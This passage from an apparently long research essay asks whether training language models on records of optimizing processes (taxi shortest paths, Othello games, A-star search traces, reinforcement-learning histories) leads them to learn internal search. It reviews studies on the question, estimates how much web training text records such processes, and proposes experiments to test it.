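| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about 32 percent of these routes contain at least one. The shortest-path model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was apparently enough to make it fail on most routes that had one.

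A model that searched for routes internally could presumably search again from wherever the detour left it. The shortest-path model's collapse suggests that it relied on something closer to stored rules. It may have needed little more, even for new trips, because every training route also contains the shortest route to its destination from each intersection along the way. The 2.9 million training routes therefore cover about 111 million intersection-destination pairs, counting repeats, and the map has only 21 million possible pairs. Many of the trips counted as new were probably the last part of a training route.

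### Was the comparison fair?

The three models differed in size and amount of training. The shortest-path model had 89 million parameters and 120 million tokens of training data. The noisy-path model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained for five passes through 1.7 billion tokens. The random-walk model also had 1.5 billion parameters but was trained for one pass through 4.7 billion tokens.

Model size doesn't explain the results. The noisy-path model was as large as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total, but it scored about as badly as the small one. Longer training doesn't seem to help either. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new model on the shortest paths for 30 passes. It scored 10.8 percent on compression, and 69.2 percent of its routes survived detours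 at the 1 percent rate, almost the same as before. However, the random-walk data contained about three times as many different routes as the noisy-path data, which could still affect the results.

The tests are a bigger problem because they favor the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues generated the routes for both metrics with random walks, so the routes were familiar to that model but very unlike anything in the other models' training data. Models also score higher on the distinction metric if they accept any legal continuation. A good predictor of shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so part of the shortest-path model's low score comes from predicting its source correctly.

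*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) supports this reading. The researchers fine-tuned an existing language model with 9 billion parameters on plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages by airplane. Some versions learned from a planning program's solutions and others from an equal number of short random walks, whose last state became the "goal". The researchers stopped plans partway and checked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. The random-walk versions did this for about 81 percent of plans, and the versions trained on good plans for about 9 percent. But probes of the models' internals detected whether an action was legal about equally well in both. Only the random-walk training taught the model to use that information for actions that a good planner would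 never take.

Emami and colleagues also tested the block-stacking models on problems with six blocks, after training them on three to five. The models trained on good plans reached the goal 59 percent of the time on average, though this varied a lot between training runs, and the models trained on random walks never did. A third set of models, trained on random walks that could not return to an earlier arrangement of the blocks, reached the goal 53 percent of the time, even though those walks were not directed toward a goal. Both successful sets of models apparently did better because their training data covered more arrangements than plain random walks usually do.

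### A compass from random walks

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of Vafa and colleagues' own models. They could reliably read the taxi's position from this activity for 99.6 percent of intersections in the random-walk model, compared with 17 percent in the noisy-path model and 13 percent in the shortest-path model. They traced the random-walk model's remaining failures to confusion between similar internal codes on long and unusual rides, rather than to a wrong map. Strengthening the code for the correct position raised that model's compression score from 52 to 69 percent.

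All three models had what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, internal activity that represents the direction of the destination and favors turns toward it. When the researchers set the compass to a different bearing, the taxi went that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees for the random-walk model, 23 for the noisy-path model and 26 for the shortest-path model. When they removed the random-walk model's compass, more than 99 percent of its turns were still legal, but its success rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent.

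It may seem odd that a model of aimless walks would learn to head for a destination. The explanation is probably that every record names the destination first. The walk wasn't trying to get there, but knowing where it ended is evidence about each turn on the way:

$$P(\text{turn}\mid\text{destination}) \propto P(\text{turn})\,P(\text{destination}\mid\text{turn}).$$

Suppose a taxi is equally likely to go north or south, and that 3 percent of the walks that go north end at the named destination, compared with 1 percent of those that go south. Given the destination, the probability of north is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. A predictor that uses the destination lowers its average loss on that turn from 1 bit to 0.81. An inert record can therefore lead a predictor to represent a goal, as long as the outcome comes before the steps. News reports often have this order, as when a headline about a river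 bursting its banks is followed by a description of the rain.

The compass was also easy to repurpose. The random-walk model normally wanders like the walks it was trained on, and on trips of 10 to 25 moves its successful routes were 3.72 times as long as the shortest ones. When Beckmann and colleagues shifted its internal activity along a single direction, successful routes fell to 1.26 times the shortest length, and the share of routes that reached the destination fell from 95 to 89 percent. This supports the worry that someone could turn predictive machinery into a tool for reaching a destination, although here the model learned that machinery from random walks rather than from the results of optimization.

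None of this amounts to internal search. A model can pick a legal turn that points toward the destination without comparing routes, and Beckmann and colleagues didn't test whether any of the models compare routes.

### Champions and random players

Kenneth Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with Othello, training one transformer on championship games and another on games made of random legal moves. Both nearly always predicted legal moves, and probes could recover the state of the board from both.

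Vafa and colleagues applied their metrics to these two models. The random-game model scored 98 percent on compression and 100 percent on distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0 percent and 27 percent. When one move in ten was a random detour, the random-game model still played legally to the end in 97 percent of games, compared with 5 percent for the championship model.

This comparison has the same weaknesses. The test positions came from random games, and a computer can generate an unlimited number of those, while the supply of championship games is limited. But if predicting skilled choices strongly encouraged general game-playing machinery, the championship model should have coped better with an unexpected move. Leela's network, which showed signs of look-ahead, was trained on much more detailed data than a list of moves. Vafa and colleagues didn't test the Othello models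 for look-ahead.

### Showing the search as well as the answer

The shortest-path data contains the planning program's answers but not how the program found them. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the record includes both. They used mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The solutions came from A-star, a standard search algorithm. A-star keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored, and always picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far plus estimated steps remaining.

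In one of their examples, a maze of nine cells, the start is at (0, 2) and the exit at (1, 0). The search goes like this:

1. Explore the start, with 0 steps taken and an estimated 3 remaining. This reaches (0, 1).
2. Explore (0, 1), with 1 step taken and 2 remaining. This reaches both (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with 2 taken and 1 remaining.
3. Explore (0, 0). This reaches the exit.

The solution is (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). A-star considered cell (1, 1) but didn't use it, so that cell appears only in the record of the search. Some models learned to write the solution directly after reading the maze, and others learned to write the whole search before the solution.

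The models that wrote out the search found optimal routes more often than larger models that gave only solutions, even with a tenth as many training mazes. When training data was scarce, the smallest model with search records beat a much larger one without them. But the search records made each training example 10 to 100 times longer, so a tenth as many mazes could still contain as much text, or more.

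The advantage of training on search records was also smaller in Sokoban. Models with 45 million parameters solved 86.8 percent of 200 test puzzles optimally when trained only on solutions, and 90.8 percent when also trained on search records. A solution-only model with 757 million parameters reached 92.2 percent, slightly below the 93.2 percent reached by a model with 175 million parameters trained with search records.

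To predict which cell A-star explores next, a model has to find the lowest total among the cells already listed. This does require comparing options by score, but the comparison is small and everything else is in the written record, so the search takes place mostly there and not in the model's layers. That is probably also why the search is easy to learn, since writing out the steps replaces one very hard prediction with many easy ones, as in the path-finding puzzles. Lehnert and colleagues measured the solution-only models' answers and not their internal activity, so those models may have searched internally too.

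In a final stage, the researchers had a model write many searches for each Sokoban puzzle and trained it further on its own shortest successful ones. After three rounds, it needed 26.8 percent fewer search steps than A-star. Because this stage selected records for length and success, the improvement beyond A-star didn't come from prediction alone.

### Predicting an agent that is still learning

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recorded how agents learn. In one task, an agent moves around a dark room of 81 cells. It observes its own position but not the goal's, and gets a reward only when it stands on the goal. Each attempt lasts 20 steps. A reinforcement learning program wanders at first, but after many attempts it goes straight to the goal.

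The researchers ran such programs on many tasks with different goals and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts onward. They trained a transformer to predict each next action, with enough context to cover several attempts, and then let it act in new tasks without changing its parameters. The transformer explored, found rewards and did better on later attempts, so it was learning by trial and error from its context alone. It also needed less experience than the programs whose records it was trained on.

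For comparison, they trained the same kind of transformer on records of experts, agents that had already finished learning. They tested both transformers on a gambling task with ten levers and 100 tries. In training, the odd-numbered levers usually paid, but in part of the test the even-numbered ones did. The transformer trained on whole learning histories found the paying levers in both cases, while the one trained on experts did much worse in both.

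An expert's record never shows a search for the right lever. A model trained on such records starts a new task with an empty context, and it has probably seen no example of how to act before knowing the answer.

The learning records in the gambling task came from an algorithm that scores every lever and pulls the one with the highest score. A common version of the score is

$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

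where *t* is the total number of tries so far and *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried that lever. The second term favors levers it knows little about. Say that after ten tries, lever A has paid 4 times out of 7 and lever B once out of 3. A scores 0.57 + 0.81 = 1.38 and B scores 0.33 + 1.24 = 1.57, so the algorithm pulls B. A predictor that expected it to stay with the more successful lever would be wrong. The obvious way to predict these choices is to work out a score for each lever and compare them, which would be internal search over ten options. Laskin and colleagues' tests were of behavior, so the transformer may have found some cheaper approximation.

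This is also the closest these experiments come to a predictor with a goal of its own. The transformer learned only to predict stored records and received no reward during training, yet in a new task it acts in ways that bring it reward. As with planned rhymes, though, it may choose an action only because a learning agent would do that next, not because of the reward that follows.

The method has serious limits. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that producing enough learning histories can take thousands of separate training runs, and that the ability to learn from context is unstable and can fade as training continues. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the choice of histories the critical design variable and lists several ways to filter or reorder them to make the improvement easier to learn. The context also has to be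 long enough to include some improvement, or the model can only copy the agent's current behavior.

### Results and working

These experiments suggest that whether a record shows an optimizer's working or only its result matters at least as much as whether the source optimizes. The working includes the options the optimizer considered, how they compared and what it did after a failure. The shortest routes and the expert histories give only results. Models trained on the shortest routes did well on ordinary trips but badly after a detour, and the model trained on expert histories did badly even when the gambling task paid out as it had in training. The A-star records and the learning histories show the working, and models trained on them could carry out the procedure on new problems.

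In the pressure formula, a record of working raises *q*, because the procedure helps predict every step, not just the final answer. It probably also lowers *c*, since each step needs only a little computation. It also makes the procedure easier to learn in training, because learning even part of it improves some predictions.

The line for lot 212 is a result, like a football score. A list of all the bids would show a little of the working, such as the price at which each person gave up, but not why they did. A list of chess moves is somewhere in between, because it shows each decision but not the rejected moves. A grandmaster's notes on the game, explaining that taking the pawn would have lost a rook, are much closer to the A-star records, but they are less complete, and people sometimes make up their reasons afterward.

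A detailed record does not necessarily show optimization. An hourly weather log follows the air step by step but contains no comparison of options. However, a computer fitting a weather model to those readings may print its error after each adjustment, and that printout records an optimizer at work even though the weather itself optimizes nothing. Sorting training text by subject would misclassify the printout as a record of plain physics.

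### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested the original question directly. Beckmann and colleagues come closest by comparing the internals of models whose data came from different sources, but they had to use models with unequal training. Emami and colleagues made the number of plans equal, but neither group looked for search.

The random walks and shortest paths in the Manhattan data also differ in how much a model can reduce its loss by understanding the source. An average intersection has about two exits, so each turn of a random walk contains roughly one bit of uncertainty, most of which is noise. A shortest path contains almost no noise, so a model that understands the source can eliminate nearly all of that bit of loss. If the shortest-path model had turned out to search internally, the reason could have been this larger possible reduction in loss.

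A fairer experiment could generate a new small, random network of paths for every example, so that no model could memorize them. In the optimizing version, the record lists the travel time on every street, then the first turn a van makes on the quickest route to a depot. In the inert version, the record lists the setting of every switch in a marble run, then the exit the marble reaches. Both answers take several steps to work out, but predicting the van's turn requires comparing several paths, while predicting the marble's exit only requires following one.

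The researchers would then have to equalize the recoverable loss, which is the gap between the loss of the best simple rule and the lowest possible loss. They could do this by adding noise and adjusting the error rates until the gap was the same for both sources. If two answers are equally common and the record is always right, a perfect predictor's loss is 1 bit lower than that of guessing. If the record is wrong 10 percent of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.47 bits, so the difference shrinks to 0.53 bits. The models would have the same design and train on the same number of examples for the same number of passes. Some of the networks should be very easy, because otherwise training might never find the procedure for either source.

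To test for search, the researchers could use activation patching, as in the chess experiments, but on the route the van didn't take. They would replace the model's internal activity for one street on that route with activity from a run in which that street is much faster. If the model then changed its answer, it was tracking how good the rejected route was, which the chess experiments did not fully establish. The same change to a path the marble didn't take should make no difference. The researchers could also briefly retrain both models on a new objective, such as finding the route with the lowest tolls. If the van model learned it much faster than the marble model, that would be evidence that learning to predict an optimizer gives a model machinery it can reuse for other goals.

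A second pair of models could learn from records that show every step, one from the search for the route and the other from the marble's path. This would separate the effect of an optimizing source from the effect of seeing the intermediate steps.

A much easier first step would be to retrain the Manhattan random-walk model on the same routes with the destinations deleted. If the compass arose only because the data gave each walk's endpoint, it should disappear.

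## How much observational text records optimizing processes

If records of optimizing processes push a predictor toward search, the strength of that push depends partly on how common those records are. Nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers have sorted web pages by topic, format, quality and reading level, but apparently not by whether the events they report came from an optimizing process or an inert one.

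Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt to measure this in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They trained classifiers to score about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of training text, on 12 features of storytelling. One feature is conflict, but it covers struggles against nature as well as against other people, so passages about a sailor in a storm and a bidder with a rival can both score high. The line for lot 212 would score low because it has no characters, although competing bidders produced the price. They also deliberately oversampled narrative text, so their figures don't show how common any feature is in the full corpus.

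In their results, scores for characters' thoughts, reasoning and motives clustered near the bottom of the scale, even with the extra narratives. Web text apparently seldom explains how people reached decisions, so most of its records of optimizing processes probably give the result without the steps that led to it.

### What surveys of web text have counted

The best figures for an estimate come from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*. They sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats. They also calculated how the shares change under two filters that developers use to pick out better text. The FineWeb-Edu filter selects pages for educational value. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The categories that matter most here had these shares, in percent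 of tokens:

| Category | Whole corpus | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Industrial (including farming and mining) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| *Format:* news article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| *Format:* structured data | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

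Every page has both a topic and a format, so the last two rows overlap with the others. "Structured data" includes tables of measurements, but also dictionaries and film databases.

There is no category for weather, and the topic definitions don't mention it. Long weather logs may be rare in such corpora anyway, because of how developers clean the data. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that rejects a page if more than 60 percent of its words contain no letters, unless the page looks like mathematics or code. A page of hourly temperatures or closing prices would probably fail that test, while a newspaper paragraph that mentions one temperature or price would pass.

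The news category doesn't separate news by topic. If sport were as common in news as in the whole corpus, sports news would make up about 0.7 percent of tokens, but sport's share of news may well be higher. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) surveys web text in South Slavic languages and finds that sport is the most common news topic in most of them, making up a fifth of all news in Macedonian. At the Macedonian rate, sports news would make up 1.8 percent of Wettig and colleagues' corpus.

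These labels come from language models. Wettig and colleagues had Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, label about 100,000 pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. On pages where Llama was at least 75 percent confident, the classifiers' labels matched its labels 93.5 percent of the time for topic and 91.8 percent for format. For the worst category, the figures were 87.1 and 80.5 percent. Shuffling the order of the categories and examples in Llama's instructions changed 2 to 3 percent of its own labels.

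Hojel and colleagues labeled a far larger corpus, of 24 trillion tokens, with subject codes modeled on the Dewey system that libraries use. In Dewey's system, code 551 covers geology and weather and code 796 covers sport, so anyone could use the published labels to compare how much text covers an inert subject and how much covers an optimizing one. The most specific codes are less reliable. The labeling model's agreement with two other language models was 0.88 for broad subjects and 0.63 for the most specific ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

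In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released labels for more than three billion documents, using categories that include 18 content types and 37 business sectors. They warn that the models that supplied the training labels may share errors with the model that checked the results. None of these projects shows that a person would sort the pages the same way.

Filtering changes the shares more than labeling errors of a few percent do. In the whole corpus, politics, finance and sport together have 5.5 times the share of science. After the FineWeb-Edu filter, science has 15.8 percent and the other three together have 13.7. Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mixture of topics that would best prepare a model for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That mixture raised science to 26.3 percent and cut sport to 0.1 percent. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a method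 for choosing such mixtures and used it for the Olmo 3 models. The share of text that records optimizing processes therefore varies between training sets, and a developer can change it a lot without intending to.

### A rule for sorting records

To estimate how much observational text records optimizing processes, we need a rule for which records count. One workable rule is to imagine changing what the process behind a record selects for while keeping the physical circumstances the same. If the recorded value would probably be different, the process is optimizing.

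Air temperature at noon and the magnitude of an earthquake are inert by this rule, because neither results from a selection process whose criterion could be changed. The price of lot 212 counts as optimizing, since it would have been different if the bidders had wanted chairs. A football score also counts, since it would have been different if one team had been playing for a draw. Evolved traits count too. If an animal's ancestors had left fewer offspring when they had large livers, its species would probably have smaller ones.

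Many records depend partly on somebody's choices and partly on things nobody chose. Suppose the patient with tremors gets a drug that lowers blood ammonia, and the doctor adjusts the dose after each test. The next reading depends on the doctor's target and on how damaged the liver is. A wheat harvest depends on the variety breeders selected, the planting date the farmer chose, and the rain. A more careful method would count each such record as a fraction, based on how much of the recoverable loss comes from somebody's choices.

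The rule applies only to observational text, which excludes a lot of prices. Product pages make up 11.5 percent of the corpus, and a shop that lists a desk at £400 on its own website chose that price, so the page isn't observational. A newspaper report of the same price counts as observational because the newspaper didn't choose it.

Newspapers add another complication because editors choose which events to report. They report the temperature on the hottest day of the century but not on an ordinary day. The weather isn't an optimizing process on either day, but a model that predicts newspaper text can lower its loss by learning what editors find interesting.

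### A rough estimate

The estimate below combines Wettig and colleagues' measured topic shares with guesses about what each topic contains. No study supports the guesses, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing what the answer depends on.

Finance, sport and politics can stand for optimizing processes (22.7 percent of tokens), health and industry for mixed ones (8.2 percent), and science for inert ones (4.1 percent). The other 18 topics, which make up 65 percent of tokens, can also count as mixed, because most of the events they cover were partly controlled by people, such as journeys, meals and court cases.

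Most of the text in any topic doesn't report an observed event. It gives advice or opinions, or tries to sell something. Suppose sentences that report events make up 10 percent of the tokens in the six named topics and 5 percent in the others. For a high estimate, suppose they make up 40 and 20 percent. The shares of the whole corpus, in percent of tokens, are then:

| Type of record | Low estimate | High estimate |
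|---|---|---|
| Optimizing | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| Mixed | 4.1 | 16.3 |
| Inert | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| All observational text | 6.8 | 27.0 |

If all the mixed records count as inert, optimizing records make up 2.3 to 9.1 percent of the corpus. If they all count as optimizing, the range is 6.3 to 25.4 percent. The optimizing share of observational text alone ranges from about a third to 94 percent, depending only on how we choose to classify mixed records such as those of the patient and the harvest. Better measurements of topics wouldn't narrow that range much.

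The small inert share is probably the most robust part of the estimate for unfiltered web text. People write mostly about what people do, and even the science category includes engineering and biology, which contain many optimizing and mixed records. But with the same guesses, the FineWeb-Edu filter would raise the inert share to between 1.6 and 6.3 percent, slightly above the share of purely optimizing records.

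These figures are based on whole sentences, but most of the words in a sentence about an event don't state its outcome. A match report might begin "Rovers beat City 2–1 on Saturday" and continue with a paragraph about what the manager thought of the referee. The match determined the winner and the score, but the manager chose what to say about the referee and the reporter chose how much of it to print. If one token in ten states an outcome, outcomes of optimizing processes make up only 0.2 to 2.5 percent of the corpus.

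The commentary may also encourage a model to learn about goals, since the manager and the reporter both have some. As Hubinger and colleagues noted, modeling people may help wherever people wrote the training data, even when the subject is the weather. But this incentive arises because people wrote the text, and it has little to do with whether optimizers produced the reported events. Most of the incentive would remain if every match report were removed from a corpus.

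### Why token share is the wrong measure

A large share of tokens doesn't imply a large push, because the pressure formula multiplies each share by the bits that search would save. Suppose 1 percent of a corpus consists of moves by strong chess players, and that search would save 0.5 bits on each token. Another 5 percent consists of prices, for which a simple formula is nearly as good as anything else, so search would save only 0.01 bits. Averaged over every token in the corpus, the savings are

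$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005 \text{ bits}.$$

The chess moves contribute ten times as much with a fifth of the tokens. The shares and savings are invented, but they illustrate a problem with the estimate in the previous section. Its three optimizing topics include many prices and results that can be predicted quite well without search, or that nobody can predict.

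*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) similarly separates a word's average loss from its total loss, which is the average multiplied by the number of times the word occurs. A common word with a low average loss can have a higher total than a rare word with a high average.

Total loss is still the wrong measure, because some of it is noise. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) states that, for sources whose statistics don't change over time, the lowest possible loss per token falls toward the source's *entropy rate* as the context grows. The entropy rate is the uncertainty that remains however much of the past the model has read. The model can gain from context only the information that the past contains about the future, which is zero for coin tosses but positive for temperatures on a steadily warming morning. The rule applies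 whether or not the source optimizes.

An experiment with artificial data shows that the size of a loss is a poor guide to how much of it is recoverable. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) used random sequences whose true entropy, the loss no model can avoid, could be calculated. For one source, the entropy was 7.2 bits per token, and the model lost a further 0.40 bits because of its own limits and the limited data. For a noisier source, the entropy was 9.8 bits, but this further loss was only 0.19 bits, so a better model had less to gain. These figures exclude several bits that both models lost by memorizing repeated data.

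Nobody knows the true entropy of ordinary text, so researchers have to estimate how much of a model's loss training could remove. In *Rho-1* (2024), Lin, Gou and colleagues compared a model's loss on each token with that of a reference model trained on high-quality text. They then trained the model only on the tokens where its loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. *Know Your Limits* (2025) uses trained models to estimate the inherent uncertainty of a corpus or a single token. Once a model's loss gets close to the estimate for a corpus, further training should bring little general benefit.

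*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found that predictable tokens quickly reach almost zero loss, after which the model learns little from them, as with the copied steps in the path-finding puzzles. If a newspaper headline gives the score, the model can copy it into the first paragraph, so most of what it can learn from the score comes from the first mention.

Methods that rely on a reference model can mistake predictable text for noise, which matters a lot here. If only a search could predict a certain chess move and the reference model doesn't search, both it and the model it is compared with will have a high loss on that move, so the move will look like noise. Similarly, the first step in the path-finding puzzles would look random to any model that had learned only to copy, even though the connections determined the answer.

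Measuring the pressure toward search would require comparing a predictor that searches with an otherwise similar one that doesn't. Carlson's chess experiment came close by giving Stockfish's evaluations to one of two similar models. A comparable test for prices or elections would need a program that searches over what bidders or candidates might do. Multiplying each improvement in prediction by the number of tokens it affects would then give a figure for the whole corpus. This would be a lot of work, but more informative than a perfect count of topics.

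### Synthetic text and reinforcement learning

Many developers train current models on *synthetic text* (text written by another model) as well as human records, and nearly all leading developers also use reinforcement learning.

It is hard to find out how much synthetic text goes into a typical model. Hojel and colleagues note that developers of openly released models rarely disclose what is in their training data. The corpora that Idahl and colleagues labeled include a collection of 78 million synthetic documents. They also mention a report that training was 7.7 times faster on systematically rephrased documents. In *Self-Improving Pretraining* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta propose using fully trained models to help pretrain new ones, so that safety, factual accuracy and reasoning are introduced earlier.

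*Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually detailed report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a first training stage that used 5.9 trillion tokens of what it calls natural data, such as web pages, academic papers and code. The second stage used 100 billion tokens, including many mathematics and programming problems, question-and-answer text and examples of following instructions. Some of this was synthetic. The second stage was less than 2 percent as long as the first, but it came late and concentrated on tasks with several steps.

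There are exceptions. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it used no text from language models when pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove AI-written pages from the data it collected. But it then put more emphasis on science, mathematics and code to prepare the model for reinforcement learning on reasoning.

Olmo 3's report also gives computing times for the model with 32 billion parameters. The first stage used 512 processors for 9.5 days and then 1,024 processors for 35 days, or about 40,700 processor-days. After the first release, the developers continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors. This added 4,700 processor-days, or about 12 percent of the first stage's total, without counting the earlier reinforcement learning.

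If 2.3 to 25.4 percent of the first stage went to records of optimizing processes, as roughly estimated above, training on those records took about 900 to 10,000 processor-days. The computing time for the extra reinforcement learning falls within that range. Computing time is no better than token share as a measure of pressure toward internal optimization, partly because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time writing answers. Still, the comparison shows that reinforcement learning is no longer a small final step relative to training on those records.

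Commercial developers may use more. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel argued in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that major gains in ability were coming from increased computing power for reinforcement learning. They wrote that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, most of the difference between those models came from training after the first stage.

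Synthetic text could push a model toward search more strongly than an auction catalogue because it often includes the intermediate steps. A model solving a mathematics problem may write out one method, find a contradiction and go back, which produces text much like the records of the A-star algorithm. Developers also often generate several solutions and keep the ones that reach the right answer, so an optimizing process selects the text itself. But a model can learn to imitate the style of such solutions, including the false starts, without evaluating anything.

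Reinforcement learning adds a pressure that training on stored records can't, because the reward depends on what the output achieves. If a program the model wrote passes its tests, training strengthens the computation that produced it.

A simple game shows how this could produce an optimizer. A model can pull one of two levers. The good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance that the two have just swapped. The model has been pulling the good lever, which now stops giving rewards. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped, so four failures in a row raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and then 256:99. At that point a swap is more likely than not, and the model should change levers.

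Training that only strengthens rewarded actions will favor a model that changes levers at the right time, even if nobody tells it about probabilities. One way to do that is to estimate which lever is better and choose it for its payoff. A learned shortcut is possible here too, such as the rule "change after four failures", but it fails if the payoffs vary from game to game, and developers use many varied tasks. Unlike a predictor of someone else's pulls, a model that estimates the payoffs uses those estimates to select its own actions.

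The original records are still relevant. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, and most of what the model does when that training starts comes from predicting text. Reinforcement learning could also reuse any search the model already learned for prediction. The amount of observational text about optimizers might then mainly affect how quickly later training works.

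Researchers could test this on models like Olmo 3, whose developers release versions from several stages of training. They could run the activation-patching tests from the chess experiments after the first stage, after the synthetic problems, and after reinforcement learning. A model like Microsoft's would be even better for the first comparison, because its developers did not deliberately include other models' reasoning in its early training. If signs of search appeared only after reinforcement learning, auction prices and match results could hardly have produced them on their own.
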